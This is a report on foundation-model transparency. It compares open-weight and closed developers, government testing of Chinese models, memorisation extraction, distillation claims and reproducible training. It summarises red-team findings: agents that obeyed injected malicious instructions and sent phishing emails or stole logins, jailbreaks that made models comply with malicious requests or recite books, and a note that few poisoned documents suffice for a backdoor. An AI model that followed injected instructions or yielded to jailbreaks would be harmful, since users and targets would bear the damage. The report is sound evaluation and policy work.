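The five open-weight developers have a mean score of 50, about 15 points higher than the eight closed developers' mean of 34.9. Without IBM, the open-weight mean falls to 38.8 and the lead shrinks to about four points. Open-weight developers get one of those points automatically, because publishing the weights is one of the index's indicators.

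It is a little unfair to remove the top scorer from only one group. Removing Writer, the top closed scorer, as well lowers the closed mean to 29.6 and brings the open-weight lead back to nine points. With every company included, however, the closed group has the higher median, 37 to 32. If each open-weight company is paired with each closed one, the open-weight company scores higher in only 24 of the 40 pairs.

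This relationship depends so much on one or two companies that it is weak evidence that openness brings transparency. Stanford CRFM concludes that openness "correlates with—but isn't sufficient for—transparency". The evidence that openness isn't sufficient is much stronger than the evidence for a correlation. A policymaker who knows only that a company publishes weights can predict very little about what else it discloses.

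### What DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba leave out

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are probably the best-known open-weight developers in the index, and all three rank in its bottom half. The next table shows the share of available points that each open-weight developer earned on seven topics. The last column shows the average for the eight closed developers, calculated from their published scores.

| Topic | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba | Closed average |
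|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired data | 100% | 92% | 17% | 33% | 17% | 18% |
| Size, content and availability of data | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Compute | 100% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Basic information about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 13% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 28% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
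| Monitoring after release | 100% | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 45% |

Open-weight developers do much better on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out much of this anyway. But DeepSeek and Alibaba are roughly as secretive about training data as the average closed company. Both said how much data they used but little about where it came from.

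DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose much less about risks, safeguards and monitoring than companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A closed developer has more to report about monitoring, since all use of its model passes through its own service. But this only partly excuses the three companies, because they also run consumer services.

If a risk evaluation is missing, a regulator can download the model and test it, but it has no equally direct way to get missing information about training data.

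### Other explanations for the difference

The type of customer a company serves predicts its score better than its release policy does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Among those nine, the three open-weight developers averaged 29.7 and the six closed ones 28.0, so the open-weight developers' advantage almost disappears.

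Wan and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safeguards, while most people who use a chatbot never ask. IBM advertises its models on the basis of this information. Openness might still raise scores among companies that sell to businesses, since the open-weight developers IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 80.5 and the closed developers Writer and Amazon averaged 55.5, but four companies are too few to tell.

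Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI averaged 45.0, against 33.8 for the rest. IBM accounts for most of this gap too, since the signatories' lead falls to about four points without it. The code also arrived too late to have much effect on the 2025 scores. Signing can't explain the open-weight lead, because IBM is the only one of the five open-weight developers that signed. Seven of the eight closed developers signed, although xAI signed only part of the code.

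The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Companies can reveal things in a report that no outsider could have found. Three of the five open-weight developers and four of the eight closed ones wrote their own reports, so both the open-weight and closed groups include companies with this advantage.

Comparing companies with their own past scores is fairer than comparing them with each other, but the results are mixed. Mistral's flagship was open-weight in the 2024 index and closed in 2025, and the company's score dropped from 55 to 18. It lost all 15 of its upstream points. Closing a model may well make a company more secretive, but Meta's score also dropped, from 60 to 31, even though it published its flagship's weights in both years.

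### Disclosure about pretraining in open-weight and open-source models

Developers that publish data and code as well as weights might disclose more than those that publish weights alone. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined this in October 2026 using 24 of the index's indicators, chosen because they concern pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The study covered 41 entries from 17 families of models, where an entry is one release or several variants that share a report. For 27 of the entries, the developer had published weights but little else. The other 14, which Islam and Zaman call open source, came with substantial access to the training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them.

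The open-weight entries met an average of 5.19 of the 24 requirements, compared with 16.07 for the open-source entries. The highest-scoring open-weight entries met 10, while the lowest-scoring open-source entry, the multilingual model BLOOM, met 14.

The comparison is partly circular, as Islam and Zaman acknowledge, because publishing data and code both puts a model in the open-source group and earns it points. All 14 open-source entries met the requirements for training code, replicable data and three aspects of data processing. But even without those five requirements, the open-source group would average about 11 out of 19 and the other group about 4, so the definition doesn't explain the whole difference.

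Both groups had gaps. No entry met the full requirement on overlap between training data and test questions. Only two of the 41 entries met the requirement on compute for the final training run, and none of the open-source entries reported the mix of languages in its data well enough to earn the point. This last gap matters less for open-source models because a regulator with the data can count the languages itself. A score based on documents will therefore understate how much outsiders can learn from an open-data release.

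The study also followed ten families from one release to the next. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and, for V4-Flash, 3. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave each one's share of the training text. The reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 described them only in broader terms.

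A new release can get the same total score as the previous one even if its developer stops disclosing some information. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including those for disclosing its compute provider and the amount of compute used in its final training run. A developer may have kept the same method without saying so, which means a lost point does not prove that it decided to hide something. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply. This would take developers almost no effort, and a regulator could reasonably require it.

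The study's sample leaves out most models without a technical report, so it probably makes the field look more transparent than it is. An AI model did the first round of scoring. Both researchers then checked every score, but the second researcher worked from the first's records, so there is no independent measure of how often they would have agreed. This scoring method might shift individual scores by a point or two, but it could hardly explain an eleven-point gap between the groups.

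### Risk evaluations and the most popular models

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices largely miss the added risks of published weights because those practices were designed for closed models. Writing for RAND, an American research institute, they proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

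This result is worse than the index alone suggests, and mistakes on this question are the hardest to correct. The review did not cover closed developers, so it does not show that they evaluate their models better. Still, the result means regulators should not treat the release of weights as a sign that the developer has checked what people could do with them.

Users have also moved towards models that disclose less. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Trained annotators recorded details such as data sources for 2,875 of the most popular. Models whose developers disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Some of this decline reflects a shift in downloads from small models that classify text and images to much larger ones that generate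 them.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about data that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

### Why a high score is not verification

The index scores developers on what they disclose. IBM, for example, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run. IBM earned a point because this answer was specific enough. The researchers' method does not include inspecting IBM's accounts, so a false figure with the same level of detail would have earned the same point. Likewise, eight of the 13 companies earned a point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, but the researchers did not test those protections.

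Every indicator also counts equally, so publishing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing the terms of use. This is why Anthropic's Claude 4 could outscore DeepSeek-R1 by 46 to 32. Anthropic had disclosed more, particularly about risks and safeguards, but only R1 allowed white-box testing without the developer's cooperation. A company's total score therefore doesn't measure how much of its account outsiders can check.

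The index also does not count what companies tell governments in confidence. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review covered 13 providers and more than 150 documents and focused on how providers report usage, incidents and effects on society. Some regulators may therefore know more than they did in 2024, even though public scores have fallen.

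The index is still useful to regulators as a list of the questions that companies would not answer in public, and of their reasons. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary and the company was protecting its competitive advantage. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that details of training data could help someone poison the data and that compute figures could help rivals reconstruct its methods. Like OpenAI's reasons for secrecy about GPT-4, these are much weaker objections to confidential disclosure than to public disclosure.

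## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek: what government testers can learn from published weights

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined all three without using Z.ai's servers and published its findings on 8 July.

### How CAISI runs a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under its own control. It chose a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. Using the developer's recommended settings, it then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. Without this check, a tester could mistake its own configuration error for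 a weakness in the model. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without wording that Z.ai recommends.

Another agency could test the same weights years later, but the model is only one part of a test. On 8 July CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Two weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly reported 24% for the same model. The difference must come from the test setup, the scoring or chance. To repeat a test exactly, a second agency needs the questions, software and settings as well as the weights, but CAISI keeps some of its questions private.

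CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals in place. Because users can remove those refusals, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A tester could also remove them through further training, then repeat the dangerous-capability tests to see whether a low score came from a lack of ability or only a refusal to help. With a closed model, the tester needs the developer's cooperation to do this. CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their outer filters switched off, which the public cannot do.

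White-box access also lets a tester record a model's internal computations while it responds to a harmless request and a dangerous one, and look for internal differences between helping and refusing. CAISI's reports on Chinese models concentrate on inputs and outputs. So far, CAISI has benefited from the weights mainly by running black-box tests that the developer cannot watch, filter or switch off. These tests are valuable, but they are a small part of what the weights make possible.

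### What CAISI found

By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to an article in Just Security. The table lists them, newest first.

| Model | Report | American models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with AISI | The strongest at hacking | Well behind at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
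| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on performance, cost and security |

The Kimi K3 test differs from the others because UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the narrow choice of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

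ExploitBench contains 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

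The agencies also used AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American leaders. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. K3 performed much worse on these tests than its general reputation suggested. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had just tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public text ranking. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public.

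**DeepSeek V4 Pro.** In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as a selection of CAISI's scores shows.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
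| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2 semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On the first three tests, V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it. On the last three, which DeepSeek's report does not feature, it is 14 to 17 points behind. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on the answers. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model may have scored higher because it had practised on similar kinds of question. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its comparison more credible.

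CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method assumes one number can describe a model's ability, which makes a lag easy to measure but hides V4 Pro's strength in mathematics.

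**Kimi K2 Thinking**, released in November 2025, also performed unevenly. In CAISI's (2025) evaluation, it scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored only 40%, below GPT-5 (73.5%) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (49.5%).

CAISI also asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and counted how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

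**DeepSeek's 2025 models.** CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in the material used by agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or stole login details. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

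CAISI is an interested party. The Trump administration instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the first results as proof that "American AI dominates". But other people can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, so a biased result would be fairly easy to expose. Open weights therefore allow outsiders to check the regulator as well as the developer, a benefit that policymakers seldom mention. Private tests such as PortBench are harder for a developer to train for, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

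### Measuring how much of a book a model has memorised

Weights can also provide evidence about training data that the developer hasn't published. If a model can reproduce a long passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to Meta's Llama models, among others.

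They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the model's probabilities for each of those 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it is about 61%. To have an even chance of reproducing the passage, the model must average about 98.6% per token. A model that had never seen the text would rarely assign such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row, because the passage could have continued in many other ways.

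The researchers repeated this throughout each book. They estimated that 42% of the first Harry Potter novel fell within 50-token passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing. For the 65-billion-parameter version of the original Llama, the figure was 4.4%. The models had memorised little of most of the other books.

Without exact probabilities, a tester has to ask the model for a passage repeatedly and count how often it appears. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand would take a thousand attempts, on average, to appear once, and a book contains thousands of passages. With the weights, the tester can calculate each probability without generating any text.

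*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later showed that closed models memorise books too. The researchers gave four commercial models the start of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 produced 4% and then refused to continue.

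So a regulator can sometimes prove memorisation without the weights. A low figure is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 may have memorised little of the book, or it may have memorised much more but produced a refusal instead of the text. The probability calculation avoids this problem because it does not require the model to generate the text.

A book may have been in the training data even if tests on the weights produce a low memorisation figure, since models memorise only a small part of their training data. If the figure is high, testers still can't tell from it where the developer got the text. Meta could have taken a passage from a pirated copy, a licensed one or a fan's website, and copyright law may treat these differently.

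### What the weights cannot settle

Testers can also learn little from the weights about compute, the second of the six questions. Training the same design on 20 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would roughly double the compute, but the resulting files would be the same size. Testers can't determine from the weights which chips the developer used, either.

Downloaded files are sometimes more useful for tracing which model another was built on. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model with support from a government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that the evidence was in its configuration files, which describe a model's structure. This works when one developer adapts another's weights, but a distilled model can have a different structure from the model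 it learned from.

Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that one was distilled from the other, because AI-written text is now all over the internet. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base version of V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. A model can therefore imitate a rival even if its developer never queried the rival's service. Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's account without the training data.

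### The accusations against Moonshot

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, and that it had trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain. Moonshot denied the accusations and said its progress came from its own innovation, according to *導入月之暗面Kimi模型 美外送平台DoorDash遭眾院調查*, a news report by Taiwan's UDN.

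Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* noted that some experts doubted the claim about distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Claude clearly explained part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models block much of this work, so a copier would have few good answers to learn from. But a company that had put less effort into hacking skills would get the same results.

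Better evidence of distillation would have to come from Anthropic's and Moonshot's records. Anthropic can see which accounts sent unusually large numbers of requests and what answers they received. Payment and network records might connect those accounts to Moonshot. Moonshot's training files would show whether it used the answers, but an American regulator has no practical way to demand those files.

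The published weights could help connect the two sets of records. Suppose Anthropic kept the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts, and those answers never appeared anywhere else. Investigators could use the method Cooper and colleagues applied to books to calculate how likely Kimi K3 is to reproduce each answer exactly. If K3 were far more likely than comparable models to reproduce them, this would be strong evidence that Moonshot had trained on them. A negative result would not clear the company, which could have rewritten the answers or used too few copies for K3 to memorise them.

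Testing K3 cannot settle the accusation about chips, which depends on other evidence, such as sales and customs records, data-centre contracts, and the logs of whoever owned the machines. Proof of one accusation would not support the other, since a company could distil a rival's model on legally bought chips.

### The House report on Chinese models

A regulator can know a great deal about an open-weight model without knowing who is using it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report finds that these models are already widely used and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter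 in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers.

The committees studied Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support; Anysphere, which built its coding model on Kimi K2.5; and DoorDash, which has deployed several families of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Federal investigators have identified Chinese developers who used proxy networks and false accounts for this purpose, according to the report. This makes the accusation against Moonshot more believable, but it isn't evidence about Kimi K3.

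The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren finds this vague, because the same could be true of any AI system. He is right that the problem is not specifically Chinese, but CAISI's results contain two examples of it. Testers who questioned Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of its political bias. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks to carry out. A broader test found the problem in both cases, but a behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden would be much harder to find.

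DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted. If the hash, or digital fingerprint, of DoorDash's copy matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the file on the way. Secure formats matter because some older formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file. These two checks protect DoorDash's computers from a tampered download, but a dangerous model would pass both if its developer had published it that way. Treating output as untrusted is more useful against such a model because it limits the damage whatever caused the bad output.

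### Why testing after publication comes too late

CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and the one on GLM-5.2 after 22 days. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That would help companies decide whether to adopt a model. But thousands of people could download the weights in those three days, and they would still have their copies after a bad result.

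CAISI and AISI published their findings on Kimi K3 while its weights were still private. They reported that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own and that its safeguards did not prevent this. Moonshot released the weights anyway, as TechInformed confirms. An early test can only change a release if the developer acts on it or a government has the power to intervene.

Developers can also invite outside testers. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee fixed in advance regardless of the outcome. Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, and another developer could adopt them for testing before a release. Concordia AI published this assessment on 26 November, though the version number suggests the model dates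 from 13 August.

A government can still restrict how people use a model after its weights are published. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, point out that it is unclear how the order applies to models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs. A ban's scope becomes harder to define as more developers build on the weights.

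China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese release in advance. Brand and Lambert report that its commerce ministry has proposed requiring official approval before companies share frontier models abroad, but under the draft, open-source technologies would be approved automatically.

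## OLMo, Apertus and OPEN-1B: what published training data adds

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro as much as it liked, but it could not find out what DeepSeek had trained the model on. An open-data release discloses this. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, lets anyone search its training data. The Apertus project, led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, also promises that its data leaves certain material out. OPEN-1B, from the company Gensyn, allows the most thorough check, because outsiders can repeat its training and confirm that it produces exactly the published weights.

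| | OLMo 3 | Apertus 1.5 | OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2025 | October 2026 | September 2026 |
| Parameters | 7 and 32 billion | 8 and 70 billion | 1.61 billion |
| Training data | Drawn from a corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens, plus later training sets | 15 trillion tokens of text, then 2 to 4 trillion of text, images and audio | 400 billion tokens |
| Can outsiders search the data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
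| Can outsiders repeat the training exactly? | No | No | Yes |

### Searching OLMo's training data

*Olmo 3* (2025) promises access to "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency" that went into the models. Ai2 followed them with OLMo 3.1 three weeks later, according to an update to its original announcement, also titled *Olmo 3*. InfoQ (2025) describes the two main datasets as Dolma 3, a 9.3-trillion-token corpus for pretraining, and Dolci, a set of examples that teach the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Publishing Dolci matters because this later training shapes how a model behaves toward users, and a developer could easily publish the web text and withhold these examples.

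A person reading day and night would need more than 50,000 years to get through Dolma 3, so outsiders depend on software. Ai2's tool, OlmoTrace, finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It uses an index that lists every position in the training text in order of the words that follow, so a computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OlmoTrace keeps the long and unusual passages, since a phrase like "on the other hand" could have come from anywhere. It then fetches training documents that contain those passages and ranks them by how closely they match the conversation.

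OlmoTrace's results can be disappointing. When the software developer Simon Willison tried OLMo 3, it wrongly described him as a co-founder of Cohere and a former Anthropic employee. OlmoTrace highlighted several training documents, but none had anything to do with him. This is to be expected from phrase matching, since the model had probably assembled the false claim from common fragments and no training document contained it.

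A match between a model's output and its published training data proves that the passage was in the data, but the model might have written the same words without it. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters contain no links back to the texts that shaped them. *Olmo 3* claims that researchers can trace chains of reasoning to their original training data. That claim is therefore too strong if it means that researchers can identify which training data caused the reasoning.

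Finding what caused a model's behaviour takes an experiment, and OLMo's intermediate checkpoints make one possible. A researcher who suspects that a group of documents caused it can start from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them, continue the training without them, and see whether the behaviour still appears. This is expensive with a 32-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Ai2 released a cheaper set of models, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, and pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. A university or a regulator could afford that. But experiments on these models would not reveal the cause of a behaviour that appears only in large models.

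### What the Apertus team removed

The first Apertus models, released in September 2025, were trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, made by training those models further. The team lists every dataset it used, with its version and licence, and publishes the code it used to prepare the data. The project is most unusual in how it treats people who did not want their material in the data.

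Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt. A new request affects only future visits, but developers often train on archives of crawls that go back many years. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have thousands of older articles in those archives. The Apertus team therefore applied opt-outs retroactively, removing pages from earlier crawls if the site had since opted out.

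An outsider can check whether sites that had opted out were excluded by searching the prepared data for their pages. A closed developer could promise the same exclusion, but nobody outside could test it. An opt-out covers only the owner's website, though, so copies of its articles on other sites may remain in the data. Opting out after training has finished also doesn't change the published weights.

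The team also removed personal information and used only sources with permissive licences. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that software for finding personal details makes mistakes. They add that a model can sometimes infer sensitive facts from text most people would consider harmless, so removing names and addresses does not eliminate every privacy risk.

To stop the models from reciting their training data, the Apertus team used a technique called the goldfish objective. Normally, a model learns to predict every token in a passage. Under the goldfish objective, the training code doesn't train the model to predict a small share of the tokens, so the model has to guess them when reproducing the passage. The code omits the same tokens whenever the passage appears, because otherwise the model could learn them from another copy.

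By the calculation Cooper and colleagues applied to books, a model that gives each token in a 50-token passage a 99% probability has about a 61% chance of reproducing the whole passage. If the training code left out one of those tokens and the model gives it only a 20% probability, that chance falls to about 12%. Leaving out tokens therefore makes long quotations much less likely, but a model can still guess correctly, especially when the missing word is obvious. Zingg and colleagues doubt that a copyright holder would accept the technique as sufficient protection, and nobody yet knows whether a court would.

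Even the Apertus team cannot fully document the origin of some of its training data. In the last stage of training, the models learned from answers that other AI models had written, and an AI judge scored some of those answers against the project's published charter of values. The answers are public, but the models that generate such text are often not open. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which one model picked up traits from another through the text it had generated. A model trained entirely on public data can therefore still inherit a bias from a model that is not open.

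### Why the same recipe produces different weights

OLMo and Apertus come with everything needed to train a similar model, but following the recipe exactly would still produce slightly different weights. An outsider therefore can't use retraining to prove that the published data produced the published model. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B to solve this problem.

The main difficulty is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order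 that depends on the hardware. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the one before, so they spread through the whole model.

Many programs offer a setting that gives the same result every time on the same machine. This isn't enough for an audit, because the auditor will probably have a different machine. Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library of operations that gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. It fixes the order in which numbers are added and the points at which the computer rounds. Where machines behave differently, RepOps copies the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other machines do the same.

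The order of the training data causes a similar problem, because in most training software it depends on how many GPUs share the work. Gensyn instead calculated a single sequence of text from a published starting number, then divided it among the machines. Anyone who uses the same number gets the same sequence, whether they have 48 GPUs or one.

### How an outsider audits OPEN-1B

The training took 80,957 steps. In most of them, the model processed 1,152 sequences of text, about 4.7 million tokens, before adjusting its weights. An audit of one step works like this:

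1. During the original training, Gensyn's software calculated a hash at each step. The hash covers the batch of data, the proposed changes to the weights, the weights themselves and the optimiser's records, which are running averages that help set the size of each change. Gensyn published these hashes, along with a full checkpoint for every 100 steps.
2. The auditor downloads a checkpoint and the training data, and the audit software works out which text the model processed next.
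3. One computer does the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another. It adds up their results in the same order as the original cluster did.
4. The software adjusts the weights and calculates a new hash. If even one bit differs from the original, the hashes will not match.

An auditor who wants to check a step between two checkpoints presumably has to replay the steps that lead up to it as well.

One replay verifies only a small part of the training. But each step begins with the weights that the previous step produced, so if auditors confirm the starting weights and every step after that, they have proved that the published data and code produced the final weights. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share this work because it is too much for one person. At the speed they measured on an H100 GPU, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half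 years for all of them, and a home computer would take far longer.

The chain of checks has to be complete, or nearly so, because a backdoor needs only a few poisoned documents, and a dishonest developer could in principle put them all into one step. Every other step would still pass, since the hashes record what really happened after the tampering. Outsiders who checked a random half of the steps would have only a 50% chance of checking the bad one. People can audit OPEN-1B fully, but the paper gives no count of the steps that outsiders have checked, so it does not establish that they have done so.

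Auditors also have to trust the RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. Keeping it proprietary is an odd choice for a project meant to remove the need for trust. A second library, written independently to the same rounding rules, would be a good safeguard.

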